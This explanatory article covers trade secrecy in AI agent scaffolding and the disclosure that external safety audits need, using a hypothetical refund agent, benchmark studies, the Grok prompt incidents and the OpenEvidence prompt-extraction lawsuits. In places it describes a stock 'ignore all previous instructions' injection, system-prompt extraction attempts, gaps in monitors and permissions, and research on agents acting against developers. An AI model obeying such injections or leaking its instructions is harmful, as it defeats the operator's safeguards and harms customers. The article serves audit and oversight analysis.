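# Trade Secrets in Agent Scaffolding and External Safety Audits

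## Agent scaffolding, outside audits and the conflict over disclosure

An AI agent is a computer system that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as searching records, running code or moving money, with little human direction. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in and produces text but cannot open a database or send a payment by itself. Developers therefore surround it with instructions, software and rules, together called scaffolding, that connect it to other systems and limit what it can do there.

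AI companies and the outside auditors who check their safety claims now disagree over the disclosure of agent scaffolding. Much of what an agent can do and what stops it from doing harm depends on its scaffolding as well as its model, so auditors ask to see the scaffolding. Developers often treat it as a trade secret, which is roughly information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret.

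### What the scaffolding contains

Engineers also use the word "harness" for this layer. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven agents, most of them built for programming, and treated "harness" and "scaffold" as near-synonyms. The scaffolds range from about 100 lines of code to a million. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness by its functions, which include determining what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the agent stores information and when a run may stop.

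Most scaffolds have similar parts. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, which the user normally does not see. Tools are functions the model can call to read or change something outside itself, and tool permissions determine which of those actions the agent may take, on what data and with whose approval. Memory carries information from one step or session to the next. Monitors check the agent's inputs or proposed actions. Orchestration logic is the code that decides which model or tool runs next, what each one sees and when to stop. The boundary of a scaffold is not entirely settled. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) also counts the choice of model and its settings as part of the harness.

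In a hypothetical example, a software company sells online shops an agent that handles customer refunds. Its system prompt is several pages long and instructs the model to ask for an order number, apply the shop's returns policy and look for patterns that the company has come to associate with fraud, such as a customer reporting the same item broken twice. The agent has five tools, and a permission table sets a rule for each.

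| Tool | What it does | Rule in the permission table |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Reads an order record | Only orders of the customer who is signed in |
| Policy search | Reads the shop's returns policy | No restriction |
| Refund | Pays money back | Up to $100 after the monitor's check; above that, an employee must also approve; only to the card that paid |
| Email | Writes to the customer | Only to the address on the account |
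| Handover | Passes the case to an employee | Always available |

The last two parts of the scaffold are a routing program and a monitor. The routing program supplies the orchestration logic and keeps the running record of the conversation, which serves as the agent's memory. The monitor is a second model that reads each proposed refund before it is issued.

Suppose a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The routing program classifies the message as a refund request and passes it to the main model with the system prompt and tool descriptions. The model responds with a request to look up the order. The program checks that request against the permission table, runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation. After a policy search, the model proposes a $60 refund. The program pauses and sends the conversation and the proposal to the monitor. If the monitor does not flag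 the proposal, the program pays the refund, emails the customer and ends the run. If the main model has not finished within 20 steps, the program hands the case to an employee.

The model processes the prompt as text, along with everything else it receives, and may fail to follow it. Ordinary code enforces the permission table, so a $400 refund cannot go out without an employee's approval, however persuasive the customer's message is.

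The design follows common advice. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, which also uses refunds as an example, recommends rating each tool's risk by factors such as whether the action is reversible and how much money is at stake, and it suggests human approval for large refunds. It also describes an attack in which a message tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and pay out $1,000. A model might obey that message, but the invented agent's permission table would still hold the payment back, and its monitor might also catch the manipulation. Without those two parts, the same model could send the money. Leon Staufer, a Cambridge researcher, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that safety-relevant behaviour emerges from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies, and not just from the underlying model.

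### Why developers guard it

A scaffold is valuable partly because it is expensive to get right. OpenAI's guide advises developers to add safeguards as they encounter new failures, so a mature scaffold reflects what its developers learned from past mistakes. In the refund agent, the line about items reported broken twice may exist because a shop lost money that way, and a rival who obtained the prompt would learn the same lesson without the loss.

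The evidence that tuning also improves performance is less clear than developers' secrecy might suggest. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) examined the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents on command-line tasks, and found that the same model often scored very differently under different scaffolds. The gaps were substantially larger than the usual measurement error, but the comparison was observational and included only what teams chose to submit. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran four models with four scaffolds on the benchmark's 89 tasks. The choice of scaffold affected every model, and MiniMax's average score differed by 18 percentage points between two scaffolds.

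However, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested three production scaffolds across seven models and found that switching scaffolds changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same setup. The scaffolds' costs differed by amounts that depended on the model. Better scaffolds may also help stronger models less. In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), an automated search tried ten candidate scaffolds for a fairly strong model, each on 89 tasks. None did better than the starting scaffold, which solved 70.8% of the tasks.

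These results conflict less than they first appear to, because both direct comparisons found that the best scaffold depends on the model. The value of a developer's scaffold may therefore lie mostly in how well it fits one model, and a competitor with a different model would gain less from copying it. That somewhat weakens the commercial case for secrecy, at least as far as benchmark scores go. It matters less for the refund company, whose fraud rules and approval limits would be useful to a rival using any model.

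Scaffolds are also easy to copy, since they consist of text and code. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming agent, Claude Code. The release exposed around 500,000 lines across roughly 1,900 files, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). It potentially allowed competitors to work out how the scaffolding functions and improve their own products, though it did not include the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic attributed the leak to human error in packaging the release, not a security breach. Barbaste and colleagues later used a circulating copy of the source code for their study.

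Developers can copy each other's scaffolding without a leak. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same agents one quarter apart and found that OpenAI's Codex had adopted Claude Code's vocabulary for "hooks" (points where users can attach their own code) word for word, and had added a feature for importing Claude Code sessions. Copies can also be hard to recognise, because someone can keep the working design of an agent "skill" (a package of instructions and code) while rewriting its wording. *SkillTrace* (2026) presents a method for tracing this kind of reuse.

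Patents offer limited help. The applicant must describe the invention well enough for others to reproduce it, and the patent office ordinarily publishes the application 18 months after filing. A US patent also commonly takes two years or more to issue, and scaffolds change much faster than that. In the one quarter that Barbaste and colleagues measured, developers moved behavioural rules from prompts into configuration files, and the researchers had to revise three of their earlier observations. The refund company would probably be selling a different scaffold by the time its patent was issued.

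Some developers publish their scaffolds, including OpenAI for Codex and Google for Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. But for a company that wants to keep its scaffold to itself, secrecy is the cheapest protection, and it takes effect immediately.

### The conflict, and who might see the scaffold

To protect its scaffold as a trade secret, a company must keep it from people who are free to use it or pass it on, but an external audit requires someone outside the company to see it. If the refund company publishes its prompt and permission table, competitors can read them and they stop being trade secrets. But if no outsider sees them, shops and their customers have only the company's word that the monitor exists and works.

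In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that many details relevant to safety and security are "legitimately confidential", but argue that meaningful assurance requires independent access to non-public information. Some of those details would be sensitive even if a company had no competitors. For example, a fraudster who knew that refunds up to $100 need no employee's approval could split a $180 claim in two to avoid review.

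However, a company can disclose information without publishing it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. Much therefore depends on who receives the information, and there are three main audiences.

The public is the widest audience. It includes the shops that might buy the refund agent and the customers who use it, but also competitors and fraudsters. The company can't inform some of these people without informing the rest, and it can't take the information back. A regulator is a government authority that may have legal power to demand information and legal duties to protect it. It might require the company to hand over the permission table and records of blocked refunds, then keep both confidential. A contracted auditor receives what its agreement with the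 company provides for, and is usually bound by that agreement to secrecy. How much of the scaffold an auditor needs to see depends on the claim it is examining.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give full reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version for everyone else.

### Who does the auditing

Demand for commercial firms that audit for a fee is likely to grow, because six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire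 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Desai (2026), chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment company Schellman, criticised the accord in *Schellman CEO* for a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance services, so Desai has a commercial interest in the answer. A more general worry is that hired auditors depend on the companies they examine for income, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay them.

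Non-profit evaluators usually come from research. METR, which measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems, ran a pilot exercise in February and March 2026 on the risk that agents inside AI companies might act against their developers' intentions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' intermediate reasoning, which companies do not normally release. Non-profit evaluators can still depend partly on the companies they evaluate. METR states that companies have given it access and free tokens, the units of model usage. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's independence and the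 state of its science.

Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have also tested AI models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety issues that developers then fixed. But a government tester may not be a regulator. It may have the technical staff to examine the refund agent but no power to demand the permission table or penalise the company for what it finds.

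### How much is public now

Outsiders can learn little about the safety testing of most agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues collected public information about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, from price to memory design, and gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Eight fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents.

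The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related fields across the 30 agents. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents. Only four agents, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, had an agent-specific system card, in which the developer reports on the safety and testing of the agent itself and not just the model inside it.

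Business agents had the widest gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat agents. The refund agent would fall outside the Index, which excludes products built for a single kind of task, but a shop could build a similar agent on a business platform that the Index covers, such as HubSpot's Breeze. HubSpot discloses that an outside company tested Breeze for security weaknesses, but it doesn't disclose the method or the results.

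These figures do not show that trade secrecy is the reason for the missing information. Staufer and colleagues relied on public sources and marked a field "None found" when they found nothing, and "None" only when they could confirm that the thing did not exist. A company may have run safety tests and kept the results private, or it may never have run any. It may regard testing as the model supplier's job, or fear that publishing details would help attackers. Developers cleared up little of this. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports a response rate of 23%, with substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

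A developer can also keep its scaffold secret and still publish safety results. Anthropic's Claude Code was closed-source when Staufer and colleagues compiled the Index, yet it was the only agent for which they found information in all eight safety fields.

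## What an auditor learns from the scaffold

Readers of Claude Code's published safety results can learn how the agent behaved in tests that Anthropic chose. An auditor who can also read the agent's scaffold may learn why the agent behaved that way and which of its limits would hold in situations that nobody tested. But an auditor can answer some safety questions just by running the agent, and for those the developer has a fair reason to keep its scaffold private.

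### What each part can show

The system prompt shows what the developer told the agent to do. Suppose the refund company's prompt tells the model to offer store credit first and to mention cash only if the customer insists. A tester would notice the pattern after a few dozen conversations, but couldn't tell whether the company had asked for it or the model was doing it without being told. Tests for dangerous capabilities raise a similar problem. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the system prompt can help evaluators work out whether a model failed to answer a dangerous question because it lacked the ability or because the prompt restricted it. Testers can sometimes get a model to recite its prompt, but they can't be sure that the text is complete or accurate.

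Tool permissions determine the worst the agent could do. A tester who talks the refund agent into paying $400 without approval has proved that it is possible, but a failed attempt proves much less, because the next one might work. An auditor who reads the permission table and the code that enforces it can establish that the refund tool will reject the payment whatever request the model sends.

Orchestration logic determines when the safeguards run. If the refund company's monitor doesn't respond, the routing program could hold the refund, or it could pay after five seconds so that customers don't have to wait. Someone reading the code would quickly see which it does. An outside tester would have to make the monitor fail, and probably can't.

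An auditor learns more about a monitor by testing it than by reading its instructions. The refund monitor is a model, and nobody can work out from them how often it will miss a fraud. The auditor has to give it fraudulent and honest requests, then count the frauds it misses and the honest requests it flags. Testing through the customer's chat window works poorly because, when a refund doesn't go through, the tester can't see whether the main model declined to propose it, the permission table blocked it or the monitor flagged it. The auditor needs to see the monitor's responses or run it separately.

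Logs record what the agent did in real use, which no new test can recreate. An auditor could search the refund logs for payments above $100 that no employee approved, or check whether employees approve every request within two seconds. But the logs contain only what the developer chose to record, and they are full of customers' personal data.

### A rare fault in the refund agent

Suppose that in an update, the refund company's engineers write the $100 limit into the system prompt but mistakenly leave it out of the refund tool's row in the permission table. The model almost always follows the prompt, but about one request in 10,000 happens to contain wording that leads it to pay a larger refund without approval.

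If a fault affects an average of one in 10,000 requests, an auditor who cannot see the scaffold and tests the agent on 300 randomly chosen requests has about a 3% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^300). For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 30,000 requests. If customers send the agent 50,000 requests a month, the fault will occur about five times a month.

A reader of the permission table may see the problem at once, because the limit appears only in the prompt and no code enforces it.

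The calculation somewhat understates what testers can do, because they don't have to choose requests at random. A tester who tries to manipulate the agent would probably find the fault sooner, and 30,000 automated requests may be practical for such a simple agent. But some faults depend on conditions that the tests never include, such as a refund in a foreign currency, and more tests of the same kind won't find them. Charnock and colleagues argue more generally that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs.

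An auditor who only reads a scaffold's code can miss problems, because code that looks sensible can produce bad behaviour once a model runs inside it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same safety questions directly and through three simple scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether models refuse the right requests. One scaffold let the model reason and use tools in a loop, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the answer. Each changed the overall rate of safe responses by less than one percentage point. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts for separate "workers" and combined their answers. It lowered the rate from 75.9% to 68.6%.

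An engineer reading the code could have found a likely cause of the drop in scores. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, and the workers usually didn't receive the answer options. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions can alone move scores by about 5 to 20 points. Much of the drop may therefore come from the change in question format rather than from less safe behaviour.

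But the engineer could not have predicted how the same code would affect each model. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8 points. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration. These research scaffolds had few of the parts of a commercial product, whose effects would probably be even harder to predict from the code.

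### How much the scaffold changes test results

An auditor who tests a model in a different scaffold from the one customers use may get the wrong answer. The size of the error depends on how much scaffolds affect results, and the evidence on this is mixed.

Some of the largest effects come from comparing a crude scaffold with a good one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three models on 100 software-repair tasks, running each combination of model and scaffold twice. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 55.0% of the tasks in a minimal scaffold, 58.5% in one with better context handling and retries, and 63.5% in one that also checked the model's work and recovered from errors. For GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the range was 52.5% to 65.5%. Within any one scaffold, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart.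 But the researchers picked models with similar coding scores and deliberately built scaffolds that differed, which favoured a large scaffold effect.

Comparisons of mature scaffolds, such as *What Does a Harness Buy?*, often find smaller effects. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three programming scaffolds on long AI research tasks with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A model's best score out of three attempts varied by at most 0.035 between scaffolds on a 0-to-1 scale, and the models kept the same ranking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often agents took planted shortcuts instead of doing a task properly. When the models were moved from their developers' scaffolds to a shared one, GPT-5.4's rate went from 50.9% to 58.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's went from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant.

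Small tests can also exaggerate the scaffold's effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's average score on 15 customer-service tasks ranged from 0.400 to 0.667 depending on the scaffold, a difference of four tasks. But when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet in an unchanged scaffold, its score changed by two tasks.

For a safety auditor, underestimating what an agent can do is more worrying than overestimating it. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 performed 20.5% better in Anthropic's own agent framework than in the testers' general-purpose scaffold, although the comparison covered only ten scenarios. GPT-5.2 gained just 1.3% from OpenAI's framework. An auditor who tested only with a general-purpose scaffold could have judged GPT-5.2 about right but considerably underestimated Claude Opus 4.5.

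An auditor who tests a model in the wrong scaffold wouldn't fix the problem by running more tests. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks and estimated how reliably the results rank systems and models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold. For models considered apart from their scaffolds, it was 0.148 to 0.841, and even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097. This offers the developer some reassurance, because an auditor who tests the finished agent exactly as customers use it can compare it reliably with others without inspecting the scaffold. But those results may not carry over once the developer changes the scaffold.

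Benchmarks like these also leave out much of what a safety auditor cares about. A rule that an employee must approve large refunds won't raise an agent's score on software repair, and might lower its score on a customer-service test that rewards speed. Zhang and colleagues propose that anyone who reports an agent's score also publish a "harness card" listing its permissions, human approval points, tools, memory and error handling. Under that proposal, the refund company would have to publish much of what it wants to protect in order to report a score.

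### Grok and the limits of a published prompt

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X. It had three public failures in 2025 that users or xAI traced to its instructions.

In February, users asked Grok to explain its reasoning about who spreads the most misinformation, and it replied that it had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of doing so (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). An xAI engineer said an employee had made the change and the company had reversed it. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the change had got around the company's review process.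 xAI promised to tighten its review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish its prompts on GitHub.

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to the public prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Verge reported the change on 7 July. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Because xAI had published the prompt, outsiders could read a plausible cause of the failure a day before it happened.

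xAI gave a different explanation. It blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which it said was independent of the language model and had been active for 16 hours, in a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update had supposedly made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users and had given it unintended instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

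In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison looked for that instruction in the history of the published prompts and didn't find it. He also noted that xAI updated the public collection by hand. So outsiders could tell that the published prompts were an incomplete record of what Grok had received. But they couldn't check whether the upstream code had caused the failure, or whether the "politically incorrect" line had contributed. An auditor would have needed the orchestration code and logs of the full text that reached the model to check either possibility.

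An auditor who visited xAI once a year, or even once a month, would probably have missed an update that lasted only 16 hours. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend automated monitoring for configuration changes between full audits.

### Levels of access

Auditors usually describe their access to a model with three terms. With black-box access, they can send the model inputs and see its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. With white-box access, auditors can examine all of the model's internal calculations and retrain it as they choose.

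These terms describe access to the model, not to the scaffold. The refund company probably rents its model from a larger developer. If so, it couldn't give an auditor white-box access to the model, but it could still show the auditor every line of its scaffold.

Charnock and colleagues therefore treat access to the model, information about it, and time separately. Their taxonomy, published in January 2026, has three access levels (AL), and each includes what the levels below it provide. The table omits training data and the developer's own test results, which the taxonomy also covers.

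| Level | Access to the model | Information about the scaffold and safeguards | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including raw reasoning and versions without safety training | System prompt, permissions and tools, design of filters and monitors | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including word probabilities, filter responses and some retraining | Detailed settings for tools and data access, sampling settings | At least 20 business days |
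| AL3 | White-box, plus direct testing of the filters | Architecture of the agent scaffolding, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They think leading companies could reach AL2 today, but as of January no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

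The taxonomy is for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and it fits an audit of safeguards less well. An auditor of the refund agent would need the orchestration logic, which appears only at AL3, to find out what happens when the monitor fails to respond. The same auditor might need only black-box access to the model. Charnock and colleagues allow for this, saying that a company need not provide the same level of access in every respect. The taxonomy also omits logs of ordinary use, where the auditor could find payments that had already gone wrong.

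### Whether less access would do

Developers could argue that auditors don't need deep access because more testing can make up for seeing less. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested a version of this idea in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (25 November 2026). They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's internals each probe could access, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

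| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much do a model's average predictions differ between two groups? | Did the developer report the model's response to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
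| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Compute (probe size) | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

A hidden layer is a stage of calculation between a model's input and its output. The researchers revealed these layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

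On the fairness task, seeing more of the model reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. For probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. It makes sense that access mattered little, because the fairness gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

Manipulation detection was very different. The researchers scored it from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). Probes given only the model's predictions stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. The raw score added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, so the gains did not simply shrink with each step of access.

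Lie detection, scored in the same way, showed the clearest diminishing returns from added hidden layers. The first layer added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data helped but didn't fully replace access. Probes given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while those given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92. Probes given 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. With all 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

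The probes scored that high only on the kind of lie they were trained on. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds of lies, and more access or data sometimes lowered the score. The value of access also depended on the model. With only the reply text, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so a rule based on one model might require too much or too little access to another.

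These results support the developers' argument in part, because some access matters but more doesn't always help, and extra data can sometimes take its place. However, Goyal and colleagues varied access to model internals, not to scaffolds. That difference matters in the lie-detection task. In the training examples, a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the researchers withheld that prompt from the probes. An auditor who could read it would have seen the instruction to lie without access to the model's hidden layers. Reading the prompt would be less useful for detecting lies that no one ordered, such as those a model tells under pressure from a user.

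The refund agent is a better test of the argument as it applies to scaffolds. The developers are largely right if the question is whether the agent refuses refunds more often to customers with foreign names, because an auditor can send matched requests under different names and compare the agent's decisions without seeing the prompt. The argument also has some force for the one-in-10,000 fault, provided that the company lets the auditor run 30,000 realistic tests on an exact copy of the agent.

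Testing alone cannot verify a company's claim that no refund above $100 can go out without an employee's approval. Even 30,000 tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that failures occur in fewer than about one in 10,000 similar requests, and a fraudster who found the right wording could use it repeatedly. To verify the claim, the auditor must read the rule and the code that enforces it, then confirm that customers are using that same code, which outsiders could not do for Grok.

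To check this claim, the auditor would need only the refund row of the permission table, the code that checks that row, and every route by which the agent can pay out money. The company could keep its fraud rules secret. But if the company also claimed that it never tells the agent to mislead customers, the auditor would have to read the entire prompt, including the fraud rules.

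## When a scaffold is a trade secret and what ends the protection

The refund company can generally show its fraud rules to an auditor without losing trade secret protection or a claim against a rival who copies them, provided the auditor has a legal duty to keep the rules secret. The company may have more trouble showing that its scaffold is a trade secret in the first place, because any customer can learn something about how the agent works by talking to it.

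### The legal test

US companies can sue over stolen trade secrets in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Its definitions are in section 1839 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021). Almost any kind of business or technical information can qualify, including computer code, and the owner doesn't have to register it. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, breaks the definition into separate conditions:

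- The information is not generally known, and people who could profit from it cannot readily ascertain it by proper means.
- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has actual or potential economic value because it is secret.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, has a similar test. Information is secret only if it isn't generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. The refund company's rules could therefore be secret in Europe only if other developers of customer-service agents didn't know them. The test applies to the information as a whole, including how its parts fit together, so a company can protect an unusual combination of ordinary parts. US law also allows this, because the U.S. Code lists "compilations"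 among the things that can be trade secrets.

### How the refund agent would fare

A court would probably treat the parts of the refund agent's scaffold differently.

Much of the system prompt is common knowledge. Many shops ask for an order number before they issue a refund, so the company can't claim that practice as a trade secret. The patterns the company associates with fraud are a better candidate, since it learned them from its own losses. But the prompt is the part of the scaffold most exposed to outsiders, because the model might repeat some of it to a customer who asks.

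The permission table is probably the weakest of the company's claims. The model never receives the table, but customers can work out some of what is in it. Someone who notices that a $95 refund arrives in seconds and a $105 refund takes a day could guess that an employee reviews anything above $100. A rival could learn most of the other rules in the same way, or guess them because they are unsurprising, such as the rule that the agent can only look up the signed-in customer's orders.

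Of a scaffold's parts, the orchestration code probably has the strongest claim to trade secret protection, because it runs on the company's servers, where neither customers nor the model can see it. A patient tester might discover that the agent hands over a case after 20 steps, but couldn't recover the code that makes it do so.

However, the company would have to tell a court exactly what is secret about the code. JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* describes a case in which the federal appeals court in Chicago rejected a software company's claim because the company hadn't proved that its information was a trade secret. The lower court had said that describing what software does without explaining how is like reporting the theft of an apple pie recipe without identifying the recipe. The refund company could claim the particular rules by which its code decides what the second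 model sees and what happens if that model doesn't respond, but not the general idea of having a second model check refunds.

All three parts could have value because they are secret. Copying the code, for example, would save a rival engineering time. The mixed evidence from benchmarks would probably matter little, because potential value is enough. The $100 limit is a harder case because fraudsters would benefit most from knowing it. The US definition requires only that someone else, not necessarily a competitor, could gain economically from the information. Under the directive's preamble, information also has value if leaking it would harm the owner's business or financial interests.

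### Reasonable measures

The law doesn't require perfect security. US courts look for steps such as confidentiality agreements, access limits, document labels, staff training and requirements to return materials, according to the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Weil's lawyers expect courts to ask for more when the secret underlies a chatbot that anyone can use. A developer may need to test whether users can extract its prompt, log conversations to investigate misuse, and record how it responded when the model disclosed something it shouldn't have.

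Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* recommends similar controls, such as filtering the prompt out of the model's output, limiting repeated queries, and keeping sensitive logic where a user's message can't reach it.

The refund company could apply that last piece of advice to its fraud patterns, which are now in the main model's prompt, where a customer could extract them with one clever message. If the company moved them into ordinary code or into the monitor, which never writes to customers, they would be harder to extract and the company would have better evidence that it had tried to protect them. An auditor would then have to ask for the monitor's instructions as well as the prompt.

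A company that ignored these precautions could lose protection even if nobody had ever extracted anything. Suppose the refund company kept its orchestration code in a folder that every employee, contractor and trial customer could open. Even if rivals had never seen the code, the company would have trouble arguing that it had taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

### Misappropriation and reverse engineering

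A company that owns a trade secret can sue only for misappropriation, not for every use of the same information. Misappropriation roughly means acquiring the secret by improper means, or using or disclosing it without consent when the person knows, or should know, that it came from improper means or a breach of confidence.

Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. The U.S. Code expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from the definition. A rival would be liable if it bribed an employee of the refund company for the prompt, but not if it wrote the same prompt after suffering the same frauds, or if it requested refunds as an ordinary customer and worked out the $100 limit from the results.

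European law is similar. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists observing, studying or testing a publicly available product among the lawful ways to acquire a trade secret. Under the directive's preamble, parties can agree by contract not to reverse engineer a product, though national law may limit this.

The scale and method of the testing can affect whether it is lawful. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the defendants had used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public insurance website in four days. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that no individual quote was a trade secret, but the US appeals court did not think that settled whether taking so many was lawful. The same law firm considers it an open question whether breaking a website's terms of use turns reverse engineering into misappropriation.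 The statute's text gives some support to both answers. Its definition of improper means mentions a duty "to maintain secrecy", and a user who agrees not to extract a prompt has made a promise, but not obviously a promise of secrecy.

### The OpenEvidence suits

OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company whose AI system answers doctors' medical questions, sued three competitors in 2025. The lawsuits gave US courts a chance to decide whether extracting a system prompt is misappropriation, but all three ended without a decision on that question.

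| Defendant | Filed in 2025 | Main allegation | Trade secret claim | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway Medical | 26 February | Tried to extract the system prompt, using false credentials | Yes | OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 |
| Doximity | 20 June | Tried to extract the system prompt | Yes, but OpenEvidence withdrew it | Settlement, reported in October 2026 |
| Veracity Health | 26 June | Used answers to more than 600 questions to build an imitation | No | Settlement, reported to the court in October 2025 |

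OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleged that Pathway's co-founder, Louis Mullie, tried dozens of times to get OpenEvidence's system to disclose its instructions, often by mixing these requests with medical questions. It said Mullie had opened an account using a Florida medical professional's identification number. OpenEvidence called the system prompt one of its "crown jewels". The company accepted that businesses commonly test competitors' products, but distinguished studying a product's answers from extracting its instructions. It compared the latter to a soft drink maker sneaking into a rival's factory for the recipe instead of buying and tasting the drink.

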